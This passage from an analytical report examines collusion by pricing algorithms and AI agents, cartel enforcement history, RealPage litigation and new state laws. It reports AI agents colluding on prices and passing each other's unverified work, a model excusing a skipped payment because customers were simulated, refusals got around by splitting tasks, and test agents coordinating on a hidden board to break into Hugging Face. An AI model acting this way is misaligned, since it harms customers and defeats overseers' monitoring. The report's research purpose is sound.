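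Enforcement by the second pair was weak. Price cuts of 5 percent or less were still profitable after the other agent matched them, while cuts of 20 percent lost money. A deliberate price war would have deterred the cheating rival in training and earned more than matching its cuts. None of the language models learned to wage one unaided, because they tried it too rarely to learn that it was profitable. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to do so in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars into the training, the language model learned to wage them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones.

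The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and each learned from about 100,000 periods of play. The untrained models ranged up to 120 billion parameters and included several from OpenAI, but Tran and Yu did not test other companies' leading models or agents that can use tools. The test could also miss an agent that ignores a single price cut but punishes repeated cheating. Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as evidence that language-model agents can't collude.

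Keppo and colleagues would object that customers pay the same high price whether or not anyone enforces it. They argue that authorities should look at whether high prices emerge and persist, because nobody can see how a language model reaches its decisions. That seems right for measuring harm, but enforcement still matters for predicting how long the harm will last. A competitor with a better agent could profitably undercut the pair that never punishes, but it would have to expect retaliation from the pair that matches price cuts.

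### When the reward stops or the partner changes

If nobody enforces a high price, removing the reason for it might be enough to end it. Cahyono tested this idea outside a market, using an experiment designed by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which agents are told to check each other's work. Shi and colleagues found that agents passed work without the required evidence in 94 percent of runs across ten models. Cahyono let this behaviour develop in 15 pairs of agents for each of three models, saved the pairs' histories, and restarted them under different conditions.

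Pairs that never received the reward did not collude, but pairs that had started colluding often continued after it ended. When Cahyono told the agents that the reward had ended, both GPT-6-Luna agents still passed each other's work in 56 percent of episodes, compared with 83 percent under a continuing reward. The rate was 97 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 100 percent under a continuing reward, and 100 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both conditions. Collusion stopped completely when Cahyono erased both agents' memories.

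When one of the two agents was replaced and the reward was removed, the newcomer never colluded, but the old agent kept passing unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its decisions, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to pass unverified work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Newcomers running on a different company's model usually colluded as well.

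Q-learning programs lose most of their collusion when they get a new partner, because they have adapted to one rival's prices. Cahyono's agents seem to have learned a general shortcut that they apply to any partner. That shortcut may not involve loyalty, since the agents rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted once they could exchange complete evidence.

It is therefore uncertain whether a price cartel would be equally persistent. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and an auction, but new agents there did not start out competing. If agents charge high prices from the start, an experimenter can't tell whether an old agreement survived or a new one formed. In a real market, a firm that replaces its pricing agent might pass the old agent's notes to the new one, which could preserve its pricing habits even if the new model comes from another company.

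### Simulations and instructions

Many of these agents know or suspect that their customers aren't real. The instructions in Lee's experiment call the market a "game" with "rounds". In the Arena, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, though human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 often excused its conduct by pointing to the simulation. For example, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

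This awareness could bias the results in either direction. An agent might fix prices in a simulation because nobody gets hurt, but refuse to do so in a real shop. Another might behave well because it suspects a safety test. In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization", so knowing the rule did not reliably stop it. The experiments don't show how the same model would act if it believed that real customers would pay.

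The wording of agents' instructions also affects their behaviour. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in wording altered how far prices rose. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, telling two agents to look further ahead raised prices from the competitive level to 22 percent above it. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to their trained agents' instructions, and most of them opened at that price. Of 19 trained agents based on Qwen3-0.6B, 12 then kept to it and abandoned what they had learned. The Arena's instructions encourage ruthlessness by telling each agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

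The results still matter despite their sensitivity to wording, since firms will also instruct their agents to make money. But that sensitivity makes it hard to apply any single figure for how often a model colludes to other settings. Companies have begun to use language models for pricing. Keppo and colleagues mention a small shop where Anthropic let Claude set the prices, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares. They also note that such uses are too recent to have produced much public data. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that the expense of asking a language model for a price at every sale is a practical obstacle.

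A firm could get an enforcer by instructing a language model to act as one. Qwen3-8B did not punish price cuts when told only to maximise profit. When Tran and Yu told it to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the competitive price, it kept prices at the monopoly level. It responded to a cut by lowering its own price by 1.72 times as much, which made cheating unprofitable.

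## What do cartels and criminal groups gain from machine enforcement?

No court will enforce an agreement between members of a cartel or criminal group, so they have to punish breaches themselves. They also have to monitor one another without outsiders noticing, and anyone who learns of the agreement, from directors to secretaries, might report it.

### How cartels check their members' sales

In the early 1990s the five major producers of lysine, a feed additive for pigs and poultry, secretly set quotas for the world market. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the producers enforced these quotas. Each company reported its monthly sales to a manager at one member, Ajinomoto, who compiled a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less.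 The citric acid cartel used a similar system and had Swiss auditors check the figures. In November 1991 that cartel decided that one member had to buy 7,000 tons from another.

The method is much older than these cartels. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid $4 for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows that, in the markets it models, firms cannot sustain any collusion by punishing every firm equally, but they can by making firms that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short.

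The cartels were vulnerable because they relied on members' own reports. Ajinomoto, for example, hid 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors. An invoice can prove that a company made a sale, but not that it made no others.

In the 2011 model, the cartel deals with this by becoming more likely to break up when total reported sales are low. A member that hides a sale avoids a payment but puts the whole arrangement at risk. The drawback is that the cartel sometimes collapses when demand was weak and everyone had reported honestly. Suppose that n firms sell μ tons in total in an average month and m tons in the best possible month, and that competition would set prices at cost plus a fixed margin. The model then implies that this threat destroys at least the following share of the extra profit from collusion:

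(n − 1) × (m − μ) / μ.

If average sales are 100 and the maximum is 120, the loss is 40 percent with three members, 80 percent with five and 100 percent with six. Reliable sales data would make the threat unnecessary, so machine monitoring could make collusion worthwhile in markets with more sellers. The gain would be smaller where demand is steady. If the maximum were 105, five members would lose only 20 percent, which may help explain why the lysine cartel largely succeeded with unreliable reports.

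### Protection for sale

Criminals also can't go to court to enforce their deals with one another. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta described the Mafia as an industry that sells protection to people who trust neither each other nor the state. If a cattle breeder and a butcher each expected the other to cheat, both would pay a third man to guarantee the sale. Mafia groups have also enforced price agreements among legal businesses too numerous to police one another.

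In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Gambetta observed that criminals sometimes give each other incriminating information about themselves. This information works like a deposit, because anyone who betrays a partner can expect to be exposed in return. Relying on a human protector is risky, since he can raise his fee, keep the money or side with the richer party. Software could take over his bookkeeping and some of his judgement, though not his ability to threaten violence.

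### What software could replace

| Colluders' difficulty | What they have used | What software could add |
|---|---|---|
| Members misreport their sales | Monthly reports and auditors | Continuous checks of orders, deliveries and payments |
| No court will make a cheat pay | Compulsory purchases, price wars, violence | Deposits that a program pays out after a breach |
| A go-between learns everyone's secrets | Trade associations and data-collection companies | An AI inspector that reports only breaches |
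| Quotas become outdated | Meetings of executives | Frequent renegotiation by AI agents |
| Accomplices may confess | Small circles and layers of management | AI agents in place of some accomplices |

With continuous checks, Ajinomoto would have had to remove the hidden tonnage from its freight and payment records as well as its sales reports.

If members lose a deposit when they are caught cheating, a cartel can deter cheating with a lower chance of detection. In the worked example from the start, deterring cheating required at least a 7.5 percent chance of discovery each month. If a cheat who was caught also lost a deposit of 50, a 4.4 percent chance would be enough. But a program that pays out deposits has to identify who cheated, and if it relies on members' reports, the deposits give members even more reason to lie.

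Cartels have long used intermediaries to limit what members learn about one another. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes how Fides, a Swiss company, collected figures on orders, production and sales from European cardboard producers and returned only the totals. The European Commission considered that this exchange supported a cartel. Members couldn't tell from the totals which firm was cheating. An AI inspector could name the firm that exceeded its quota without revealing its customers to the others.

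Better surveillance may still matter less than the theory suggests. In the case studies of 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, new competitors ended just over a third of cartel episodes and disputes over terms ended about a quarter, while cheating ended fewer than one in ten. Internal conflict accounts for more failures in broader surveys, but these often count cheating and disagreements over quotas together. AI agents that could quickly propose acceptable new quotas might therefore help a cartel more than agents that caught every secret discount. Neither kind of agent could do much about a new competitor. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up after China's share of the market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993.

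Automatic punishment could shorten a cartel's life. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. A third had agreed on how members would compensate one another when sales departed from the plan, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though retaliation may partly be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble. But executives in the American sugar industry often ignored a violation or only matched it, and a program that punished every violation in full would remove that choice.

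### Collusion on a shared ledger

A blockchain can help sellers collude even if nobody writes the agreement into a smart contract. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2018) models two established sellers who normally see only their own customers. A seller with no customers can't tell weak demand from undercutting, so the two sometimes have price wars when neither has cheated, as in Green and Porter's model. If both help maintain a shared ledger, they can learn from the requests to verify transactions whether there were any customers that month, even if the details of each sale are encrypted.

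Suppose customers arrive in half of all months. The sellers split a profit of 10 in those months, and a seller who secretly undercuts takes all of it. Without the ledger, the deal ends for good once either seller has a month with no customers, and neither earns anything afterwards. Because this often happens when nobody has cheated, the deal fails however patient the sellers are. With the ledger, the deal ends only after real cheating, and it holds if the sellers value next month's profit at 67 percent or more of the same profit now.

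Cong and He also describe an explicit smart contract that takes a seller's profit whenever the seller serves customers reserved for a rival. Such a contract could sustain even a cartel of very impatient firms, although the authorities could easily detect and ban it. Smart contracts can also help customers by letting a new seller with no reputation accept payment only on delivery. A fraudulent seller would gain nothing by offering these terms. Overall, the technology could raise or lower prices.

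The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel considers the change more fundamental. *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, a short version of his argument, explains that colluders ordinarily need to gain more by staying in an agreement than by leaving it, and to trust one another not to denounce it. When he announced his longer article, Schrepel (2019) predicted in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* that most leniency applications, in which cartel members confess in return for lighter penalties, would end.

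That prediction seems too strong. A smart contract can punish a member for selling too much if the sale appears on the ledger, but it can't punish a member for talking to a prosecutor, because the ledger doesn't record that conversation. A firm may also give up its deposit if confessing saves it from a much larger fine, and it would have the ledger as evidence.

### Fewer people who could talk

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 cartels, which lasted 8.1 years on average. The authorities ended almost 80 percent of them. Whistleblowers triggered the investigations of the lysine, citric acid, ferrosilicon and chemical tanker cartels. The sample contains only cartels that were caught, so it can't show how often everyone involved stays silent.

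Machine enforcement could make a cartel much less likely to be reported by reducing the number of people who know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting the cartel in any year, independently of the others. If 40 people know, the chance that all of them stay silent for eight years is 0.99³²⁰, or 4 percent. If ten know, it is 45 percent. In the citric acid cartel, senior executives nicknamed "the masters" settled the broad terms, and lower-ranking managers called "the sherpas" handled the daily work. AI agents could do much of the sherpas' work, but the masters would still know about the cartel.

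Companies confess for commercial reasons too. Rhône-Poulenc, under investigation over vitamins, told the European Commission about a cartel in methionine, another feed additive. By then a competitor outside the methionine cartel had grown so large that the cartel had little effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. Software that kept a cartel profitable would therefore give its members less reason to confess, even if it replaced none of the people who knew about the cartel.

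### What police have observed

In March 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, published its main assessment of organised crime, which described criminals using AI to write fraudulent messages in several languages, impersonate people and produce images of child sexual abuse. These uses help criminals find and deceive victims or make illegal material, rather than help a gang monitor its members or punish disloyalty.

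Europol also warned that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by machines. The observed uses give this forecast some support because they show that criminals adopt AI when it saves them labour, but writing a convincing message is much easier than stopping members of a criminal group from cheating one another.

Agents have already replaced some human accomplices in espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in a spying campaign. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. Each agent saw only a task that it had no obvious reason to refuse. Criminals also keep human helpers ignorant of the whole plan, but a person may work it out and go to the police.

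### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a hidden message board and shared methods of attack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests and used models less inclined to refuse such tasks.

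In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed a second incident. During its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate tests had also coordinated through public code repositories.

These incidents differ from organised crime in motive and discipline. Nobody had told the agents to attack outside companies, and they weren't trying to make money. Anderson says the OpenAI agents were trying to get the answers to their test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how it was scored. A criminal gang also has to deter members from leaving, but Anderson's account mentions no threats between the agents. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them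 more likely to defer to the group.

The incident is still relevant to what criminals might gain from AI accomplices. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack. Such silence would be astonishing from 700 human participants. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that joined were probably not typical. Their silence doesn't show that agents doing ordinary work for a company would keep a cartel's secrets.

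### Records, refusals and warrants

The OpenAI agents reported nobody, but investigators could reconstruct what they had done and why from their messages and written reasoning. Colluders who use agents face the same risk. Executives can agree on a quota in a hotel bar without leaving a record, but software can check the quota only if the figures are written down. The European Commission compared the figures that members of a carbonless paper cartel had exchanged with their real sales, and found them accurate. A ledger that no member can alter increases this risk, because no member can destroy it when the police arrive, and encryption protects it only until someone hands over a key.

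Some models also refuse to take part, as GPT-5.5 did in Andon Labs' recent Arena runs. Dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks can get around refusals, as it did for GTG-1002. Colluders can also run a model with published weights on their own computers and train it to refuse less, but then one member controls the machine that judges the others. A secure enclave could reduce that problem if every member trusted the hardware.

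An outside provider would be more neutral, but it may keep records, notice the crime or receive a warrant. Anthropic exposed GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's service. Criminals have misjudged such providers before. Thousands bought encrypted phones from ANOM without knowing that the FBI was running the service, and in 2021 police used their messages to arrest more than 800 people.

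## What can competition law do when no person made the agreement?

Police could use the ANOM messages as evidence because people had written them to arrange crimes. Pricing software can raise prices without anyone arranging it, which makes competition law harder to apply.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors who agree on a price break this law even if the price seems fair, and the managers who made the deal can go to prison. But a firm that sees a rival's price and independently decides to match it has not made an agreement, and courts usually allow this. Courts could stop it only by ordering firms to ignore their competitors' prices or by setting the prices themselves.

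Suppose two landlords on the same street each raise the rent for a one-bedroom flat from $1,500 to $1,650 a month. Their legal position depends on how the increases came about, even though the tenants pay the same extra $150 in every case.

| How the rent rose | Where an agreement might be | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|---|
| The managers settled it over lunch | Their conversation | Illegal, and possibly a crime |
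| Both took advice from one software company | Each landlord's contract with the company | Depends on the contract, and especially on whether rivals' private data feed the advice |
| Each landlord's own program reacted to the other's advertised rents | Nowhere | Usually legal |
| The landlords' AI agents exchanged messages and settled on $1,650 | The agents' messages | Untested, but probably illegal if a court treats the agents' acts as the landlords' own |

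Competitors that use the same software company are a difficult case because a contract with a supplier is not a contract with a competitor. Tenants who sue must show either that the supplier linked the landlords in a common plan or that the supply contracts harmed competition. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. That software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, whereas RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, pooled its customers' data.

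### How RealPage priced flats

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, recommended rents. The products used rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, which RealPage took from the software landlords used to run their buildings. RealPage's models predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat and how likely a current one was to renew. The products then compared expected supply and demand at the building and recommended a rent. Records from one landlord's building could therefore influence the rent a competitor charged.

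The department alleged that other features pushed rents up. The software used competitors' figures to set a price floor and ceiling. Only the ceiling was flexible, so a recommendation could go above the range but not below it. A "sold-out guardrail" raised the recommended rent once a building reached its target occupancy. Landlords could set the software to accept its own recommendations automatically. RealPage also held meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy.

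RealPage denied that this was collusion. It argued that customers "always have 100% discretion" to reject a recommendation, according to *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a review of the litigation by the law firm Patterson Belknap. That discretion makes the arrangement looser than a cartel with fixed quotas. But a recommendation can raise rents even if landlords sometimes ignore it, particularly if accepting it takes no effort and they know their competitors are getting similar advice.

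The department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. They did not need to prove that any two landlords had spoken to each other. Their first claim was that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to share confidential data for use in setting its competitors' prices. The second was that each had agreed to use the software as RealPage designed it, knowing that this would probably align its pricing with its competitors'. The evidence included statements by RealPage and landlords about a rising tide lifting all ships. The third claim, under Section 2 of the Act, was that RealPage's private data had helped it monopolise the market for such software.

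### The terms of the settlement

In November 2025 the US Justice Department and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed on a settlement with separate rules for calculating a rent and for training the models used in the calculation. When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only the landlord's own records and public information. RealPage can train its models on other landlords' private records only if the records are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Even then, it generally can't use the rents themselves. The exception is a model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer, which needs the offered rent as an input.

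The age limit makes the data much less useful for policing a cartel. In the worked example at the start, an agreement failed once cheating took ten months to discover, so year-old records would arrive too late. The settlement also prevents RealPage from training existing models to distinguish areas smaller than a state, or future models to distinguish areas smaller than the country. A model might still learn that tenants with a certain kind of lease tend to renew, but it should not learn that landlords in one part of Charlotte can charge more.

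There is an exception for landlords with less than two years of records. If such a landlord has no comparable building of its own, the software can use the history of another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area. RealPage also can't use the same building's history for competing owners in one area.

Under the judgment, the landlord must choose any limit on how far a recommended rent can move, and the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. Each landlord also sets its own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically, and RealPage can't reward landlords for doing so. A monitor chosen by the department will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that by up to 18 months. The department can also inspect RealPage's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

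RealPage settled without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) called the deal "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Gail Slater, then head of the department's antitrust division, said in Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) that it was equal to any relief the department would otherwise have won. The settlement removes the current private data that made RealPage's recommendations most like an exchange of information between competitors. But hundreds of landlords could still price their flats with the same models, and the settlement would not stop those models from reacting to market changes in similar ways.

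The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes its proposed settlement with the apartment manager Pinnacle, a RealPage customer, which would set a stricter rule. Pinnacle could not use an outside supplier's algorithm trained on any other landlord's private data, however old, or agree with a competitor to use the same product.

### What is still in court

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Nine states are still suing the company. On 1 October, the court refused to dismiss their claims (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*), so the case can continue, but the states still have to prove it. The District of Columbia has its own lawsuit, and a judge cancelled its March 2027 trial date (Monterose,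 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Tenants also sued RealPage and about 50 landlords. On 15 October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* notes that claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue, although the headline of Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* suggests that the case is over. After legal fees and expenses, about $222 million will be left for tenants, before the cost of finding and paying them. The formula for dividing it uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market, though no court has decided whether those estimates are right. On a rent of $1,500, the overcharge would be $30 to $195 a month.

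Some state authorities have appealed these private settlements because they might prevent the states from claiming damages for the same tenants. Perlman (2026), in *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*, reports that 25 other states support their appeal. More than four years after the first tenants sued, no court has ruled on whether landlords who use such software have made an illegal agreement.

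### New state laws

New York passed a law that treats some uses of rent-setting software as agreements between landlords. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analysing the data and recommending rents or lease terms. According to the bill published by the New York State Senate, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of such software has made an unlawful agreement, even without contacting another landlord. A separate provision covers companies that help landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing the software to them. The governor signed the bill on 16 October 2025, and it took effect on 15 December.

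RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that its recommendations were speech protected by the First Amendment. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the rule for landlords. Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which a state can restrict if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. She found that New York's rule probably restricted too much speech, but called the decision a "close call".

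She objected that the statute did not distinguish private from public data. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) quotes her reading that the statute would stop a landlord from accepting advice from a consultant who had collected public rents and analysed them with software. The injunction leaves the separate provision on software companies in force and does not prevent private lawsuits. On 14 October, New York asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request later that month.

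New Jersey's law avoids some of this difficulty. Its FAIR Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers software that uses competitors' nonpublic information, and software companies that facilitate agreements or parallel pricing. Much will depend on the definition of "nonpublic". In New Jersey, information is nonpublic unless it is available free of charge, so a landlord who buys a commercial database may be using nonpublic data. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's (2026) proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, by contrast, a subscription fee alone does not make information nonpublic.

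California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence a price or other commercial term. But using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or other unlawful combination, or if someone coerces another person to adopt its recommendation. The statute could apply to a supplier that pressed shops to accept its prices, but would rarely apply to two shops whose separate programs had learned to avoid price wars.

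Connecticut's rule, part of a housing act that legislators passed in November 2025, is narrower. Since 1 January 2026 it has banned the use of revenue management software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data to set residential rents or occupancy levels.

These statutes make it easier to act against a shared supplier, but they do little about separate programs that watch public prices. In experiments, the Q-learning programs and many of the language-model agents reached high prices this way.

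### Whose act is an agent's deal?

If two AI agents exchange messages and agree on a minimum price, their exchange would look much more like an ordinary agreement to a court. The simplest response is to treat an agent's acts as those of the firm using it. Companies are already liable for price-fixing by sales staff, even when the staff disobeyed orders, and there is a strong case that a firm that gains from delegating its pricing to an agent should also bear the risk.

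The European Commission's revised 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control, so a firm can't escape liability because software set the price. European law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement, though it still lets each firm adapt independently to its rivals. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority held two online poster sellers liable for agreeing not to undercut each other on Amazon, a deal they carried out with repricing software. In that case, however, people had made the agreement before the software carried it out.

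A 2016 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice, *Eturas*, suggests where disputes about AI agents may arise. The administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies had sent them a message about capping discounts at 3 percent. The court allowed a presumption that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in collusion, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. If a rival's AI agent proposes a price floor and only the firm's agent reads the message, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew. Treating the agent's knowledge as the firm's would give firms good reason to supervise their agents, but it could also let a competitor implicate a firm by sending its agent unwanted proposals. The agent could protect its firm by clearly refusing such proposals and alerting a manager.

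The other ruling, *VM Remonts*, concerned a contractor who had prepared competing bids in a public tender. A firm is responsible for an independent contractor's collusion if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. A firm that rents an AI agent from an outside supplier might argue that none of these conditions applies. But as experiments showing that agents form cartels become better known, it will be harder to claim that collusion was unforeseeable.

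Liability after the event may not be enough to make firms careful. American law lets victims of collusion recover three times their loss. Suppose an agent's collusion brings its firm an extra $1 million at its customers' expense. If the customers discover it and win one time in five, the firm expects to pay 0.2 × $3 million = $600,000 and keeps $400,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to prevent the collusion. Collusion would lose the firm money on average only if customers won more than one time in three.

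A legal duty to prevent collusion could help, because a regulator can check a firm's precautions without first finding a cartel. Firms might have to test agents before using them to set prices, block private channels to competitors' agents and keep records of every message. RealPage's settlement contains similar obligations, including staff training and yearly certificates of compliance. Instructing an agent not to collude should not satisfy the duty by itself, since Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that such instructions often failed. The main danger is that firms would complete the paperwork but learn little about what their agents were doing.

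### Forbidding the algorithm

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington argued that programs can collude without anything a court would recognise as an agreement, so the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms themselves. Courts have looked for agreements partly because they can't directly observe a manager's strategy, but they can examine a program's code or test how it responds to invented prices. Researchers would use such tests to identify the features that sustain high prices, and the law would prohibit algorithms with those features while allowing other efficient ones.

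A forced price cut is one such test. But even a firm considering only its current profit may partly follow a rival's cut, so a ban on every price-matching response would also catch competitive behaviour. The legal limit would have to depend on the market, so firms would find it hard to know in advance whether their software was lawful. A manager's instructions might also turn a language model into an enforcer after an agency had approved it.

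A ban on threats would also miss the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtained from programs that made no threats. Forbidding certain inputs, as the RealPage settlement does, makes compliance easier to check and gives firms a clearer rule. This works well where collusion depends on private data, but where every price is public, the law may be unable to forbid any input without also making ordinary competition harder.

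### Agents that bargain in private

For now, most cases will depend on proof of an agreement. High or identical prices are weak evidence of one. Suppose one in ten markets of a certain kind is collusive, and that identical prices appear in 90 percent of the collusive markets and 60 percent of the others. Finding identical prices then raises the probability of collusion only from 10 to 14 percent. If a message accepting a price floor appeared in half the collusive markets and in 0.5 percent of the others, finding one would raise the probability to 92 percent.

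Those messages would be on the firms' computers, where customers can't see them. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in a federal conspiracy case must state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can obtain the other side's documents through the court. Customers who have only price data may therefore lose before they can look for the agents' messages. California's new statute eases this rule for claims under the state's antitrust law by no longer requiring a complaint to include facts tending to exclude independent action.

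Even full access might not give investigators enough evidence, because a firm could delete its agents' messages every night or run the agents in a secure enclave that keeps no record. Agents might also coordinate through public listings and send no messages at all. Their written reasoning would help, but it doesn't reliably show whether they would retaliate. If firms had to keep the messages, the instructions and a working copy of each version of the agent, investigators could test the agent as well as read what it wrote. These records would contain commercial secrets, so a regulator should have to justify each request for them.

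### Useful pricing software

Each of these rules could discourage software that benefits customers. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats at $1,500 a month and eight are empty. A program that detects weak demand early recommends $1,450, and five of the empty flats fill. The landlord's monthly income rises from $138,000 to $140,650, the tenants pay less and five more households have somewhere to live. ProPublica quotes a lawyer for RealPage as saying the company's use of data had produced "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". It also reports that prosecutors cited a landlord that raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software. Neither claim shows what rents would have been without the software.

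Pricing software may help landlords respond to the market and also help them coordinate. In a study of American flats, Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with the software cut rents more than others in downturns and raised them more in booms. Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination where many landlords used it. A ban on all pricing software would therefore remove a benefit along with the harm, and it might hurt small landlords most because they can't afford their own analysts.

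Most of the benefit in the example came from data on the landlord's own vacancies, which RealPage can still use. Other landlords' recent data might improve the forecast, but the settlement gives up that improvement to protect competition. If buildings fill about as quickly after RealPage retrains its models on older data as they did before, tenants will have lost little from the restriction.

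## Can the tools be built to serve treaties more than cartels?

RealPage's settlement lets landlords keep their pricing software but removes the recent private data that made it most useful for coordinating rents. Designers of AI inspectors, arbitrators and smart contracts could similarly try to build tools that help lawful agreements more than unlawful ones. But the two kinds of agreement are not obviously enforced differently, since a deposit deters a cement producer from cheating on a cartel in the same way that it deters a state from cheating on a treaty. Buterin's advice to look at who is outside the group helps a person judge an agreement, but software can follow it only if someone specifies who the outsiders are.

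### What a cartel has to hide

Most lawful agreements still work when they are made public. Two states can announce a limit on missiles, and a neighbour that feels threatened by it can object. A price cartel has to hide its existence, because customers who learned of it could sue. A missile treaty involves secrets too, such as the layout of bases, but these concern how each state complies. A tool could therefore require the parties to disclose that an agreement exists, who they are and what it restricts, and keep everything else confidential.

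This distinction would misclassify some agreements. In 1962 the United States secretly promised to withdraw its missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland. A ban on secret agreements would have prohibited both. It would have allowed the legal cartels that Stigler described, which had no need for secrecy.

Small groups also find it easier to organise than large ones. Suppose three sellers overcharge a million customers by $3 each. Each seller gains $1 million, which pays for plenty of lawyers and software, but a customer who spends half an hour on a complaint probably loses more than $3 worth of time. AI could help the customers more than the sellers, who can already talk to one another easily. If an agent charged each customer 50 cents to check receipts and join a claim, complaining would be worthwhile.

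### The case for building the tools anyway

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an April 2026 essay, argues for developing AI arbitration, confidential inspection, automated negotiation and related tools. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, calls versions of these tools "defence-favoured" if developers choose them with the possible harms in mind. It argues that better coordination could prevent wars and let AI companies be cautious together where competition would otherwise push each of them to hurry. It also thinks someone will almost inevitably build these tools, so people worried about abuse can do more good by shaping the early versions than by staying away.

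Some uses seem fairly safe to Forethought. One is an open facilitator that interviews up to 300 people, maps their disagreements and proposes a decision they can all live with. Another is software that reads a constitution or company charter and predicts how someone could abuse it. But this software would be dangerous if only a few people had it, because they could exploit the weaknesses it found.

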